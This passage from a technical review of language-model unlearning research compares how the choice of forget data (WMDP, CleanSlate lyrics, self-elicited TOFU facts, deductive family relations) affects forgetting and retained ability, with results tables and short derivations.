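| BiForget | 9,196 | 26.5 | 9,403 | 28.6 | 62.7 |

Depending on the forget data, unlearning removed almost none or almost all of the hazardous biology knowledge. The keyword data had almost no effect. The textbook data removed most of the knowledge but lowered MMLU by nearly 19 points, so the biology scores alone don't show most of the difference between the textbook and BiForget data. The filtered data gave poor results on both biology forgetting and MMLU.

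BiForget did less well on cybersecurity, where the official data gave lower accuracy with all three unlearning methods tested. The gap was widest with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which ended at 33.9% accuracy with BiForget's data and 27.1% with the official data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor knowledge of cybersecurity, which they say kept it from writing good texts on the subject. Before unlearning, the model answered only 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly.

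#### Why might self-generated data work?

Xu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for using the target model's own text. Let $p_f$ be the true distribution of the texts to forget and $g_f$ the average gradient over it, which is the direction in which an ideal unlearning step would change the parameters. Let $g(q)$ be the average gradient over synthetic texts from a distribution $q$. If similar texts give similar gradients, then

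$$\|g(q)-g_f\|\;\le\;L\,W_1(q,p_f),$$

where $W_1$ is a distance between distributions and $L$ is a constant. They assume that the model's own text lies closer to $p_f$ than an outside model's text does, and conclude that its gradient is closer to the ideal one.

The conclusion does not follow, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on each gradient error, and the error with the smaller limit can still be the larger error. The assumption is also doubtful in any field the model knows poorly, as the cybersecurity result suggests. Their direct comparison of generators is limited too. On Harry Potter, text from the target model was closer to the subject than text from two other models, but they did not compare the results of unlearning with each.

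The paper's measures of data quality don't explain the biology results either. Relevance is how close the texts' numerical representations are to that of the domain's name, and diversity is how much the texts differ in meaning. The official biology data scored lowest on both but gave the second-best forgetting. The keyword data scored almost the same on relevance as the official data but produced no forgetting.

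A more likely explanation for the official data's success is that the WMDP questions came from those papers. BiForget's data may also benefit from resembling the test in form, since much of it consists of short answers to direct questions like those in the test. Nobody has tested either explanation by holding the subject fixed and varying how closely the texts resemble the test.

Results on Harry Potter give some support to the idea that measured forgetting depends on how closely the forget data matches the test. Zhu and colleagues tested forgetting with multiple-choice questions about the story, and textbook-style data worked better than excerpts from the novels. Xu and colleagues used MUSE's measures and a form of gradient ascent that also penalises changes on retain data. In their results, the novels produced more forgetting than the textbook data (knowledge scores of 10.1 and 15.3, respectively)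 and slightly better utility. The two studies also used different models and methods, so this evidence is only suggestive. BiForget had the best utility of the three forget sets, at 20.7, but the retrained reference scores 74.5.

### The same textbook data in two papers

The textbook, keyword and filtered sets in the table above came from Zhu and colleagues, who had already tested them on the same model with two of the same methods. This is an unusual chance to see how closely another team's results match. The table below compares WMDP biology accuracy in Zhu and colleagues' 2025 experiments with accuracy in the 2026 rerun by Xu and colleagues.

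| Forget data | RMU, 2025 | RMU, 2026 | ELM, 2025 | ELM, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 27.8 | 28.4 | 56.7 | 32.2 |
| Textbook | 49.2 | 33.0 | 45.0 | 60.2 |
| Keyword | 71.2 | 70.4 | 51.3 | 65.5 |
| Filtered | 56.7 | 55.8 | 39.6 | 68.8 |

With RMU, three of the four sources agree to within about a point, but the textbook data does not. Unlearning with it left biology accuracy at 49.2% and MMLU at 59.7% in 2025, compared with 33.0% and 45.0% in the rerun. Since both scores were lower in the rerun, the two results may be different points on the same trade-off between forgetting the target and keeping other knowledge.

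The best data source for ELM differs between the two papers. The filtered data produced the most forgetting in the 2025 paper and the least in the 2026 paper, while the official data went from the least to the most.

The most likely cause is tuning. Both methods have settings that control how hard they push, and in RMU two of these vary by a factor of 100 across the range that the researchers searched. Zhu and colleagues chose settings separately for each data source with the score

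$$U=-0.5\,S_f+0.5\,S_r,$$

where $S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the forget questions and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on general tests. They then averaged the three best configurations. This rule treats a 10% loss of general ability as a fair price for 10% more forgetting, and a different weighting could select a different model. Xu and colleagues say that they follow the same settings and list the ranges, but not the values they ended up with.

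The gaps between sources also depend on the target model. They were large on Llama-3-8B, but when Zhu and colleagues ran RMU on Mistral-7B, the score fell from 67.5% to 30.9% with both the official and textbook data, and to 31.7% with the filtered data. Only the keyword data was clearly worse.

Another of their comparisons shows that a retention test can miss damage from unlearning. The forget set was CTFTime, a cybersecurity dataset that other researchers built by scraping relevant websites and filtering by length or keywords. Using it with RMU on Llama-3-8B lowered WMDP accuracy to 27.0% and left MMLU accuracy at 58.8%, both respectable results. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 75.3% to 1.8%.

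### Does composition matter more than size?

The coreset effect and the BiForget comparison are consistent. Pal and colleagues changed the size of the forget set but kept its composition roughly the same, since a random 30 of WMDP's 600 articles have much the same mixture of topics, style and vocabulary as the rest. Xu and colleagues changed the composition. On this reading, the subject and writing style of the forget data matter more than its size.

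Their comparison also shows that a larger forget set can work less well than a smaller one. For cybersecurity, the official data has 1,000 chunks and gave the best forgetting with RMU, while the filtered data has 92,737 chunks and had almost no effect. *Confess What You Know* found something similar for personal facts when it compared ways to elicit what a model remembers about an author. One set of 4,000 question-answer pairs matched the original facts much worse than a set of 300.

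These comparisons do not control for forget set size. Xu and colleagues list a batch size for RMU but no number of training steps, so RMU may not have used most of the 92,737 chunks. They also report only one MMLU score per method and data source, although each source has separate biology and cybersecurity sets, so it is hard to tell which set caused a drop.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) provides a cleaner test. It compares two ways to choose 236 forget examples for a 27-billion-parameter model, with five passes over the data in both cases. One set adds more examples to the original target set, and the other includes facts that support the target. Including the supporting facts raised the score for unlearning effectiveness with all five methods, by between 0.033 and 0.167 on a scale where scores ran from about 0.7 to 0.94, but local utility fell with all five. Composition therefore affects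 results even when size and training length are equal, at least for sets of linked facts.

These results don't support a precise estimate of how much composition matters, because they don't separate the effect of the data source from the effect of the research team. In the biology comparison, changing the source moved RMU's result by as much as 44 points. But changing the team also moved results, by 16 points for RMU on the textbook data and by 29 points for ELM on the filtered data.

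### From a song to a forget set

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, start from a request a rights holder might make: stop a model from reproducing a particular song or book. They call the process of turning such a request into a concrete set of training texts *forget set curation*, and they built a benchmark for it, CleanSlate, from 50 books and 4,616 songs in the Billboard charts. After unlearning, the model should no longer recite the work but should still be able to answer questions about it, and the benchmark includes 12,088 such questions.

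The obvious approach is to find the page with the lyrics. The trouble is that a well-known text also exists in many other places, which Jha and colleagues call its *corpus footprint*: all the documents and passages that may help a model to continue it. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. To measure the literal part of a footprint, they compute how much of a work with $m$ words appears in a corpus $C$ in unbroken runs of at least $N$ words:

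$$\text{cov}_{\ge N}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{word } j \text{ lies in a run of at least } N \text{ words that occurs in } C\big].$$

In one training corpus, coverage of that song is 94.2% with five-word runs and 56.4% with 25-word runs, spread over at least 147 documents. The measure misses paraphrases and translations, and even a difference in capitalization can prevent a match.

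Works also contain text from older sources. A recent song by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20% of the song appears, in runs of seven words, in a corpus that predates the song. A curator who deleted every source of the song's words would also delete the poem.

#### When does a text count as extractable?

Jha and colleagues slide a window over each work. The model receives 100 characters $x$, and they compute the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100 characters $z$:

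$$p_z=\prod_{t=1}^{|z|}p_\theta(z_t\mid x,z_{<t}).$$

A window is extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001. At that threshold, sampling the continuation 1,000 times gives about a 63% chance of producing the exact text at least once. A work is a possible target for a model if at least 5% of its windows are extractable. Each unlearning request covers 50 such works, except for one model, which had only 38.

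The threshold makes the measure sensitive to small changes in per-token probability. A hundred characters of English is roughly 25 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.80, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.0038 and counts as extractable. At 0.75 per token, the probability falls to 0.00075 and the continuation no longer counts. A slight loss of confidence across all text could therefore push many passages below the threshold without removing much of the model's knowledge of them.

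### Four curators and three unlearning methods

Jha and colleagues tested four *curators*, which are procedures that turn the request into forget data. Two use BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. One searches a sample of the main training corpus for OLMo 3, an open model, and the other searches the smaller mix from a later stage of its training. The third looks for the longest exact matches with the requested text in that smaller mix. The fourth doesn't search the corpora and instead uses every window of the target works. This means training on the windows used in the test, so Jha and colleagues call it "evaluation-aware" and intend it as a check on the evaluation.

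They ran SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on the forget data from each curator. The table gives the average percentage reduction in extractable windows for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first for the target works and then for all the other works in the benchmark.

| Curator | SimNPO (target / other) | RMU (target / other) | UNDIAL (target / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, main corpus | 10.5 / 18.7 | 32.8 / 35.5 | 98.2 / 83.5 |
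| BM25, later mix | 6.8 / 20.1 | 37.4 / 48.2 | 92.9 / 86.5 |
| Exact matches | 7.9 / 20.6 | 34.8 / 44.3 | 84.5 / 79.0 |
| Test windows | 100.0 / 84.9 | 67.5 / 66.1 | 100.0 / 84.1 |

Forget data produced by search engines appeared useless with SimNPO, but the same data removed nearly everything with UNDIAL. So anyone who calls a forget set good or bad should also name the unlearning method.

However, the methods ran with different settings. SimNPO made one pass over the forget data with a weight of 0.125 on its forgetting term, while RMU and UNDIAL made two passes with a weight of 1. Some of the gap between 10.5% and 98.2% probably comes from these settings rather than the algorithms.

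RMU's averages also combine very different results across models. With the first BM25 curator, RMU cut target extraction by 97.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, by 1.6% on Qwen3-8B and not at all on OLMo-3-7B. The forgetting on Llama was not selective, since the model's accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, also fell from 64.6 to zero.

With SimNPO, the three search-based curators cut OLMo-3-7B's target extraction by only 1.0% to 1.6%, even though that model learned from OLMo's corpora. The fact that most of these models did not learn from those corpora therefore does not fully explain why the searches failed.

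Across all six models that Jha and colleagues tested, training with SimNPO on the test windows cut extraction of the target by 99.4% and extraction of other works by 86.3%. They attribute the drop for other works partly to shared text, since songs borrow phrases from one another and from common sources. The retain data may also have contributed, because it consisted of Wikipedia articles in every run and so did nothing to preserve the words of other songs.

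#### Sets of unequal size

Jha and colleagues deliberately kept each forget set at the size its curator produced. They capped the search-based curators at 128 windows per work but did not cap the test windows. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first BM25 curator produced 2,901 windows, and there were 8,513 test windows. For OLMo-3-32B, the largest model, the counts were 2,737 and 67,323. Because the number of passes was fixed, OLMo-3-32B received about 25 times as many training updates with the larger set.

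Their reason is that the amount of data is part of what a curator delivers. This makes sense for choosing which curator a company should use, because a search that finds too little data has failed. But it leaves open whether the test windows worked better because of what they contained or because there were more of them. Pal and colleagues avoided this problem on WMDP by giving small subsets more passes.

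The results for single models suggest that content accounts for much of the difference. On Qwen3-8B with SimNPO, training on the second BM25 curator's 6,326 windows cut target extraction by 2.3%, while training on the 10,128 test windows cut it by 100%. Having 60% more training data probably doesn't explain that gap alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, the second BM25 curator supplied more than twice as many windows as the first, but training on them cut target extraction by only 16.7%, compared with 28.9% for the first.

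### Is it a harm if other works disappear too?

Jha and colleagues count every loss of extractable text from other works as collateral damage. This is reasonable evidence about precision, because a method that removes 84% of that text has not isolated what is specific to the target. UNDIAL's results hardly changed between the BM25 sets and the test windows, which suggests that it mainly makes the model less able to recite any text. Because the extraction threshold is sensitive, such a general effect would look dramatic.

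The percentages for target and other works are also not quite comparable. The targets all come from works the model has memorised well, while many of the other works have only a few extractable windows. If those windows tend to be just above the threshold, a small disturbance will remove them first. This could help explain why SimNPO, with all three search-based curators, cut extraction of other works on Llama-3.1-8B by more than 50% but extraction of the targets by less than 30%.

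Whether the loss is harmful depends on the work. Most of the other works are chart songs from 1970 onwards, and a company that has received a complaint about one song may be pleased if its model stops reciting the rest. But the 50 books are mostly from Project Gutenberg, which publishes out-of-copyright works. A user who asks for a poem by Edgar Allan Poe has a legitimate reason to want the exact words, and a model that can no longer supply them has become worse.

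Losses of factual knowledge and general ability are harder to excuse. Unlearning the test windows with SimNPO lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about the songs and books by 21.9 percentage points, from 34.7%. UNDIAL did far less damage with the same windows. On average over three models, it removed all extractable target text, lowered accuracy on those questions by 2.6 points and left general ability unchanged. This is close to a complete success for a company that wants its model to stop reciting lyrics altogether, but if the request covers only 50 particular works, the 84.1% cut in extractable text from other works is severe over-forgetting. Jha and colleagues report one figure for all the other works together, so it doesn't distinguish the loss of copyrighted lyrics from the loss of public-domain text such as Poe's.

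## Why does a forget set that misses or exceeds the model's knowledge fail?

Forget data can be on the right subject and still not match what the model knows. The novelist's hospital letters, for example, would leave out the illness mentioned in the newspaper profile and include an operation that the model never learned about. In *Confess What You Know*, Miso Kim and colleagues studied these two kinds of mismatch separately. Facts the model knew mostly survived if they were left out of the forget set. Including facts the model had never learned harmed its other knowledge, which is more surprising because there was nothing to remove.

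### What one update does to other knowledge

Let $g_F$ be the gradient of the average loss on the forget data F, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answers, and let η be the learning rate. One step of gradient ascent changes the model's parameters θ to

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F.$$

Now take any other set of questions D, with average loss $L_D$ and gradient $g_D$. For a small step, the change in $L_D$ is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

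$$L_D(\theta') - L_D(\theta)\;\approx\;\langle g_D,\ \theta'-\theta\rangle\;=\;\eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle.$$

The inner product ⟨g_F, g_D⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and it grows with the length of each. If D is the retain set, a positive value means that the step damages the retained knowledge, and a value near zero means that it has little effect on it. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already used a similar inner product to compare unlearning methods.

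Suppose F contains memorised items M and never-learned items N. Because the loss on F is an average over its items, its gradient is a weighted average of the two groups' gradients. The loss on the retain set R therefore rises by about

$$\eta\,\frac{|M|}{|F|}\,\langle g_M, g_R\rangle\;+\;\eta\,\frac{|N|}{|F|}\,\langle g_N, g_R\rangle.$$

As an invented example, suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the inner product of an item's gradient with the retain gradient is 0.2 for memorised items and 2.0 for never-learned ones. If the forget set F holds only memorised items, the retain loss rises by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the model never learned half of F, the loss rises by 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0) = 0.11, and the never-learned half accounts for 0.10 of that. The memorised items also have half as much weight in the update, so the direct push to forget them is weaker.

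The product should be larger for never-learned items because of both the length and the direction of their gradients. Length depends on how probable the model already finds the answer. For a single token with probability p, the loss changes with the token's output score at a rate of 1 − p. This rate is 0.01 for a memorised token with a probability of 0.99, and 95 times as large for an unfamiliar token with a probability of 0.05. On direction, Kim and colleagues argue that a never-learned fact gives the update no specific memory to act on, so its gradient overlaps broadly with that of the retained knowledge. If a model has never seen an author's birthplace, its probability for the right answer comes from general habits of answering questions about authors, which it also needs for the authors it should keep.

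When Kim and colleagues recomputed the inner products throughout training, the one for never-learned items was much larger. Because an inner product depends on both the lengths and the directions of the vectors, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference.

One possible remedy for the length problem is to multiply each token's loss by that token's probability raised to a power α, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues do. With α = 1, the unfamiliar token above would pull about 5 times as hard as the memorised one instead of 95 times. They designed the weighting to stop gradient ascent from pushing ever harder on tokens the model has already unlearned, and they tested it on facts the model had memorised. It might also help with facts the model never learned, but that would need a separate test.

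### Five requested, five omitted, five never learned

Kim and colleagues tested the mechanism with 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten question-answer pairs for each of these authors and on all the pairs for the other 180, which served as the retain set. For each of the 20 authors, the unlearning request covered five of the ten learned pairs and five pairs the model had not been trained on. They then ran 60 steps of gradient ascent, once on only the learned pairs in the request and once on all the requested pairs. The table gives the probability of the correct answers.

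| Pairs | Before unlearning | Requested pairs only | Never-learned pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested and learned | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Omitted but learned | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| Retain set (other authors) | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

In the first run, the omitted pairs lost only slightly more than the pairs about other authors. To isolate any forgetting that spreads within an author, Kim and colleagues subtract the rise in retain loss from the rise in loss on the omitted pairs. By the first-order result, this difference is about

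$$\eta\,\big(\langle g_{\text{requested}}, g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle-\langle g_{\text{requested}}, g_R\rangle\big).$$

The extra forgetting of an author's other facts, compared with facts about unrelated authors, stayed close to zero throughout training, while the same calculation for the pairs the model was asked to forget rose sharply. Training the model to forget an author's birthplace therefore affected its knowledge of her father's profession about as much as its knowledge of an unrelated author's father's profession. TOFU may exaggerate how separately facts can be forgotten, because the model learned each invented fact from its own question-answer pair. Facts about a real person often occur together in the same texts, which could make forgetting spread more between them.

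The second run shows that requesting too much damages what the model should retain. Both runs had 60 steps. After 48 steps, the probability of the requested answers was 0.350 in the second run and 0.327 in the first, but retain probability was 0.435 in the second and 0.669 in the first. The extra damage therefore did not come from longer training or more complete forgetting. The omitted facts also became less likely in the second run. An evaluator who looked only at those facts might think the broader request had worked better, when their probability had fallen along with everything else.

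The damage looks milder in the model's generated text. On the retain set, the ROUGE-L overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.640 after the first run and 0.609 after the second. The never-learned pairs made the model much less confident in its retained answers but changed their wording only slightly.

### A request for "everything about this person"

A company that receives such a request might collect every document it can find about the person and train the model to forget them all. This is risky because each additional record may contain facts the model never learned, and even a large collection can miss something the model does know. The novelist can't correct the collection because she can't see what the model has memorised.

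It is easier to match a forget set to a model's knowledge when the set is about famous people. *Opt-Out* (2024) uses 15,651 forget samples about 20 well-known entities, drawn from Wikipedia on the reasoning that language models have often memorised it. A private person usually has no Wikipedia page, and a small model may not know much of what is on a famous person's page.

The company could instead question the model before unlearning and drop every fact the model gets wrong from the forget set. This would remove many facts the model never learned, but it would not find known facts that the set is missing. It could also drop facts the model does know, since a model that fails a direct question may still produce the fact when the question is phrased differently, as Jin and colleagues found with RWKU. Facts left out of the forget set may also identify the person or let someone work out a removed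 fact.

Facts the model never learned also cause trouble under the data-level standard. If the letter about the operation was in the training data but the model never learned the fact, a reference model retrained without the letter would give the correct answer about the same probability, so unlearning should leave the model's answer almost unchanged. Gradient ascent has no check for this and keeps lowering the probability of the correct answer below the retrained model's level.

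### Getting the forget set from the model

Kim and colleagues propose CONFS ("confession to forget set"), a method that, like BiForget, takes its forget data from the target model. CONFS counts a fact as memorised if the model consistently outputs it when prompted.

Given only a person's name, the target model lists all the facts it can about them five times, with some randomness in the sampling. OpenAI's GPT-4o then breaks the answers into statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as an author, "wrote" and a book title. If the object has details of its own, the target model must supply one, such as the book's year of publication, or reply "UNKNOWN". GPT-4o turns each resulting fact into a question. The target model then answers each question five times, and the method drops the question if a separate classifier finds that these answers contradict the original answer too strongly.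 The process takes about four minutes per author.

For the 20 TOFU authors, Kim and colleagues could compare the elicited pairs with the 400 pairs that the model had learned. *Precision* is the share of the elicited pairs that match one of the 400, and *recall* is the share of the 400 that the elicited pairs recover. Before its final check, CONFS had 757 pairs, with a precision of 0.227 and a recall of 0.375. The check reduced the set to 300 pairs, with a precision of 0.430 and a recall of 0.378. It removed many apparently invented pairs without lowering recall, but more than half of the final set still matched none of the training facts, and the set missed more than 60% of those facts.

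Kim and colleagues regard these figures as conservative, because a match requires one elicited pair to cover a whole original answer, and some of those answers contain several facts. They found at least part of the answer elsewhere in the set for more than half of the missed items. In two of their examples, however, the model may connect the right city with the right person, but the elicited fact differs from the original. One original answer states that an author was born in Dhaka, while the elicited question asks which city he is "located" in. Another original answer gives Tehran as a birthplace, while the elicited pair treats it as a place of residence.

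Precision also depends on what the request is for. If the model consistently repeats a falsehood about the novelist, CONFS treats it as a target. She might well want it removed, but it counts against precision here. The method doesn't establish which document the model learned a fact from, so it suits knowledge-level requests better than data-level ones. It also handles only knowledge that can be expressed in short factual statements, not long narratives or procedures.

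A company may not want to send private details to an outside provider for the structuring steps. Replacing GPT-4o with a small open model lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.402 to 0.382 with one model and 0.373 with another.

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) reports that asking the model about a prepared list of relation types captured nearly 90% of the relevant facts. Both this version and one with lower coverage brought accuracy on the target facts to zero, so omissions did not leave the target intact in that experiment. Higher coverage did preserve other knowledge better, but someone must know in advance which relation types to ask about.

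In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present MAGE, a method that has the model name things connected with the target, keeps those it mentions often, and then asks about each one. MAGE also writes questions about neighbouring subjects to use as retain data. On RWKU with NPO, it lowered the score on forget questions from 0.678 to 0.330, while forget data written from Wikipedia lowered it only to 0.640. But the score on neighbouring subjects also fell, from 0.690 to 0.404, so a large part of the additional forgetting was not selective. The researchers expect the fictitious writers in TOFU to be harder targets, because the model has few connected memories of them for MAGE to follow.

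### Do the effects survive a retain loss and larger sets?

The experiment with five pairs of each kind used plain gradient ascent, which few engineers would choose. Kim and colleagues also ran full-size tests on TOFU, some of them with GradDiff, which adds a retention term. The table shows the probability of correct answers after unlearning, which was about 0.99 on both sets beforehand. "Free recall" means they asked the model for as many question-answer pairs as it could produce, and "RWKU-style" means they made the forget data with the RWKU benchmark's prompts.

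| Forget data | Pairs | Precision | Gradient ascent: forget / retain | GradDiff: forget / retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs | 400 | 0.983 | 0.303 / 0.331 | 0.448 / 0.843 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.430 | 0.372 / 0.621 | 0.521 / 0.781 |
| CONFS without the final check | 757 | 0.227 | 0.364 / 0.589 | 0.556 / 0.892 |
| RWKU-style | 4,000 | 0.258 | 0.385 / 0.368 | 0.633 / 0.768 |
| Free recall | 392 | 0.094 | 0.540 / 0.527 | 0.716 / 0.759 |

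Omissions remain a problem when a retain loss is added. Under GradDiff, the original pairs produced the most forgetting, followed by CONFS. The two sets with the lowest recall left the target answers with the highest probability. Kim and colleagues repeated their gradient measurements on the three larger elicited sets and again found almost no forgetting of omitted facts beyond the general decline.

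The evidence on never-learned facts is weaker. With gradient ascent, the original pairs damaged the retain set most, although the model had learned everything in them, so misalignment is evidently not the only cause of damage with this method. With GradDiff, the version of CONFS that had been checked for errors had higher precision than the unchecked version but a lower retain probability (0.781 compared with 0.892). The sets differ in size and wording as well as accuracy, so these results don't refute the mechanism, but they show that precision alone predicts retention poorly once a retain loss is present.

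A separate measurement by Kim and colleagues fits their account better. Retain loss rose more when the never-learned share was larger: by 3.53 for free recall (91% never learned), 0.31 for the RWKU-style set (68%) and 0.11 for CONFS (54%). Yet in the gradient-ascent results above, the model gave the retain answers a higher probability after unlearning with free recall than with the RWKU-style set. The RWKU-style set is ten times as large, and a longer run may have reversed the order.

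In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) had earlier compared forget sets of 20 true TOFU pairs per author with sets of 20 pairs per author elicited from the model. With NPO and a retain loss, accuracy on the target author's facts fell from 65.5% to 32.3% with the true pairs, but only to 53.0% with the elicited ones. Model utility was also lower with the elicited pairs (0.526 against 0.611), and GradDiff showed a similar drop. This suggests that a badly matched set can lower utility even with a retain loss. But when Ma and colleagues gradually replaced elicited pairs with true ones, forgetting improved for most methods and utility stayed about the same.

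Enlarging the elicited set from 10 to 40 pairs raised coverage, a measure of similarity to the true pairs, from 0.21 to 0.41, but it also raised the average number of rounds of questioning from 1 to about 36. Forgetting improved with size, but utility fell for four of the five methods. Ma and colleagues attribute the fall to the additional training steps, which is a plausible alternative to the explanation that the set included facts the model had never learned.

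The choice of elicitation method may matter less for well-known people. On RWKU's first ten targets, replacing the benchmark's own forget data with CONFS changed the scores on forget and neighbour questions by at most 0.007 with gradient ascent or NPO. These results do not contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that hiding 30% of the tokens in WMDP's articles had little effect. They hid tokens within each article, so every article still contributed some text on the subject, whereas omitting a fact about a TOFU author leaves no text on that fact.

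### Can unlearning work without retain data?

Gradient ascent on its own is a *forget-only* method, meaning it receives the trained model and the examples to forget but no other training data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) ask when any such method can match retraining in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*.

The difficulty appears in a simple classifier that labels every number at or above a threshold as positive and sets the threshold at the smallest positive example in its training data. The threshold is 3 whether the positive examples are 3, 5 and 8 or 3, 9 and 12. Retraining without the 3 would give a threshold of 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. A forget-only method receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so nothing in its input indicates which threshold is right.

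Radić and colleagues generalise this to K datasets that produce the same model but have clearly different retrained models after the same deletion. They measure the distance between the unlearned and retrained results with a Rényi divergence of order α > 1, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Let ε be the largest distance that a method guarantees for every dataset and request. They also require that the method leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete, because otherwise it could satisfy the guarantee by always returning the same useless model. Then

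$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\log K+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\log(1-u),$$

where u bounds the chance that the result lands too far from the correct retrained model when there is nothing to delete. The proof is a matter of sharing out probability. The method has one distribution of outputs for all K cases, and that distribution must put enough probability near each of K separate targets. With K = 10, α = 2 and u = 0.05, ε is at least 2.2, so no method can guarantee a close match in all ten cases.

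The bound applies only when the trained model has discarded the information that distinguishes the datasets, so it would not apply to a model that stored its whole training set. Radić and colleagues therefore also calculate how much information a model must store to support later deletions. For the threshold classifier, suppose there are 1,024 times as many possible values as training examples. On the distribution of datasets they construct, the threshold carries 10 bits of information about the data, but exact deletion of up to ten examples requires at least 100 bits.

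A similar ambiguity could arise with the novelist. Her diagnosis might appear only in the hospital letters, or also in an interview that the company may keep. If both training sets produced the same model, a forget-only method could not determine whether the retrained reference should still reproduce the diagnosis, but access to the interview would resolve the ambiguity.

This is an analogy, because two such corpora would rarely produce identical language models. Radić and colleagues do not apply their bounds to language models, which memorise a lot of their training data, and they leave open whether a method could use that memory for deletion. Their standard is stricter than the tests in most language-model research, since it requires a match with retraining for every possible dataset and request. They also assume that the forget set is an exact subset of the training data, so the theorem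 does not cover a request that includes an operation absent from that data, or a forget set that the model wrote itself.

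## What can still be recovered when only the listed facts are forgotten?

Even if a model loses every fact in the forget set, a user may be able to work one of them out from facts the model still knows. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give an example with three facts about a fictitious family:

- Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
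- Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

Suppose the forget set contains only the first fact. After unlearning, the model no longer names Wyatt as Camila's child, but a user can ask who Wyatt's father is and who Camila's husband is, then combine the answers without needing the model to reason. If both answers are Xavier, most people would conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child, although he could be Xavier's son from an earlier relationship. The two supporting facts will often survive, since unlearning one fact about a person does little to remove the others, as Kim and colleagues found with the fictitious authors in TOFU.

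### Deep unlearning

Wu and colleagues call the removal of a fact *deep unlearning* if nobody can deduce the fact from what is left. Let K be the set of facts the model knows and R a set of rules, such as

$$(X,\text{husband},Z)\wedge(Y,\text{father},Z)\rightarrow(X,\text{child},Y).$$

The *deductive closure* Ω(K, R) contains K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules repeatedly. If a method removes the facts U, it deeply unlearns the target k when

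$$k\notin\Omega(K\setminus U,\;R).$$

A *minimal* deep unlearning set is one that blocks the deduction and would stop doing so if it lost any member. The family example has two such sets. One contains the target and the fact about Wyatt's father, and the other contains the target and the marriage. Wu and colleagues score a method against whichever minimal set U* it comes closest to removing:

$$\text{Recall}=\max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|},\qquad \text{Accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}.$$

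Recall is the share of the necessary removals that a method makes, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps. Suppose the model knows the three family facts and seven unrelated ones. Removing only the target gives a recall of 1/2 and an accuracy of 1. Removing all three family facts gives a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 7/8, because one of those facts did not have to be removed.

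Any recall below 1 means that the target still follows from the remaining facts, since a method that had blocked every deduction would have removed at least one minimal set in full. (The computed value can be slightly too low, because Wu and colleagues find minimal sets by a random search that may miss some.)

The researchers built a dataset called EDU-RELAT, which contains 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, along with 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on these facts and then unlearned 55 of the relationships, one at a time. The methods were gradient ascent, NPO, the *Who's Harry Potter?* method and *task vectors*, which fine-tune a copy of the model on the fact to be forgotten and then subtract the resulting change in parameters from the original model.

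Gradient ascent could remove the target itself with little loss of accuracy, but removing the supporting facts reduced accuracy much more. At a recall of 0.8 or higher, the best average accuracy for any method and model was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. Even with a recall of 0.8, the target would still be deducible under the strict definition.

Most of this damage was logically unnecessary. Deeply unlearning one target can require removing more than ten facts, but at an accuracy of 0.77, the model loses about 160 of the dataset's other facts. The forget data contained only the target, not the supporting facts, so recall could rise only through side effects on other knowledge. These side effects mostly affected facts about family relationships. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy at this level of recall was above 0.8 for biographical facts but only about 0.6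 for relationships.

The definition also depends on which rules are in R. In EDU-RELAT, children take their father's surname if he is in the dataset, but the rules cover only deductions from one relationship to another. A method could remove the fact that Xavier Ross is Wyatt Ross's father and get a perfect score, even though their shared surname still suggests it. Separately, two of the ten printed rules for deducing someone's child would wrongly count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as well. This is probably a misprint, because the list lacks the rule used in the paper's family example.

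### Supporting subgraphs

Real facts rarely come with a complete list of inference rules. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore collect the facts an unlearned model still accepts and ask another model whether the target fact follows from them.

Wei and colleagues treat knowledge as a graph in which people, places and organisations are points and relations are arrows between them. The *supporting subgraph* of a target fact contains the arrows on paths of up to three steps from its subject to its object. They take candidate entities and relations from YAGO3-10, a public database of more than a million facts, and ask the unlearned model whether each candidate fact is true. The model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They keep a fact if "Yes" is the most likely answer and the entropy of the three probabilities, a measure of uncertainty, is at most 1 bit, so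 the probability of "Yes" can be as low as 0.5.

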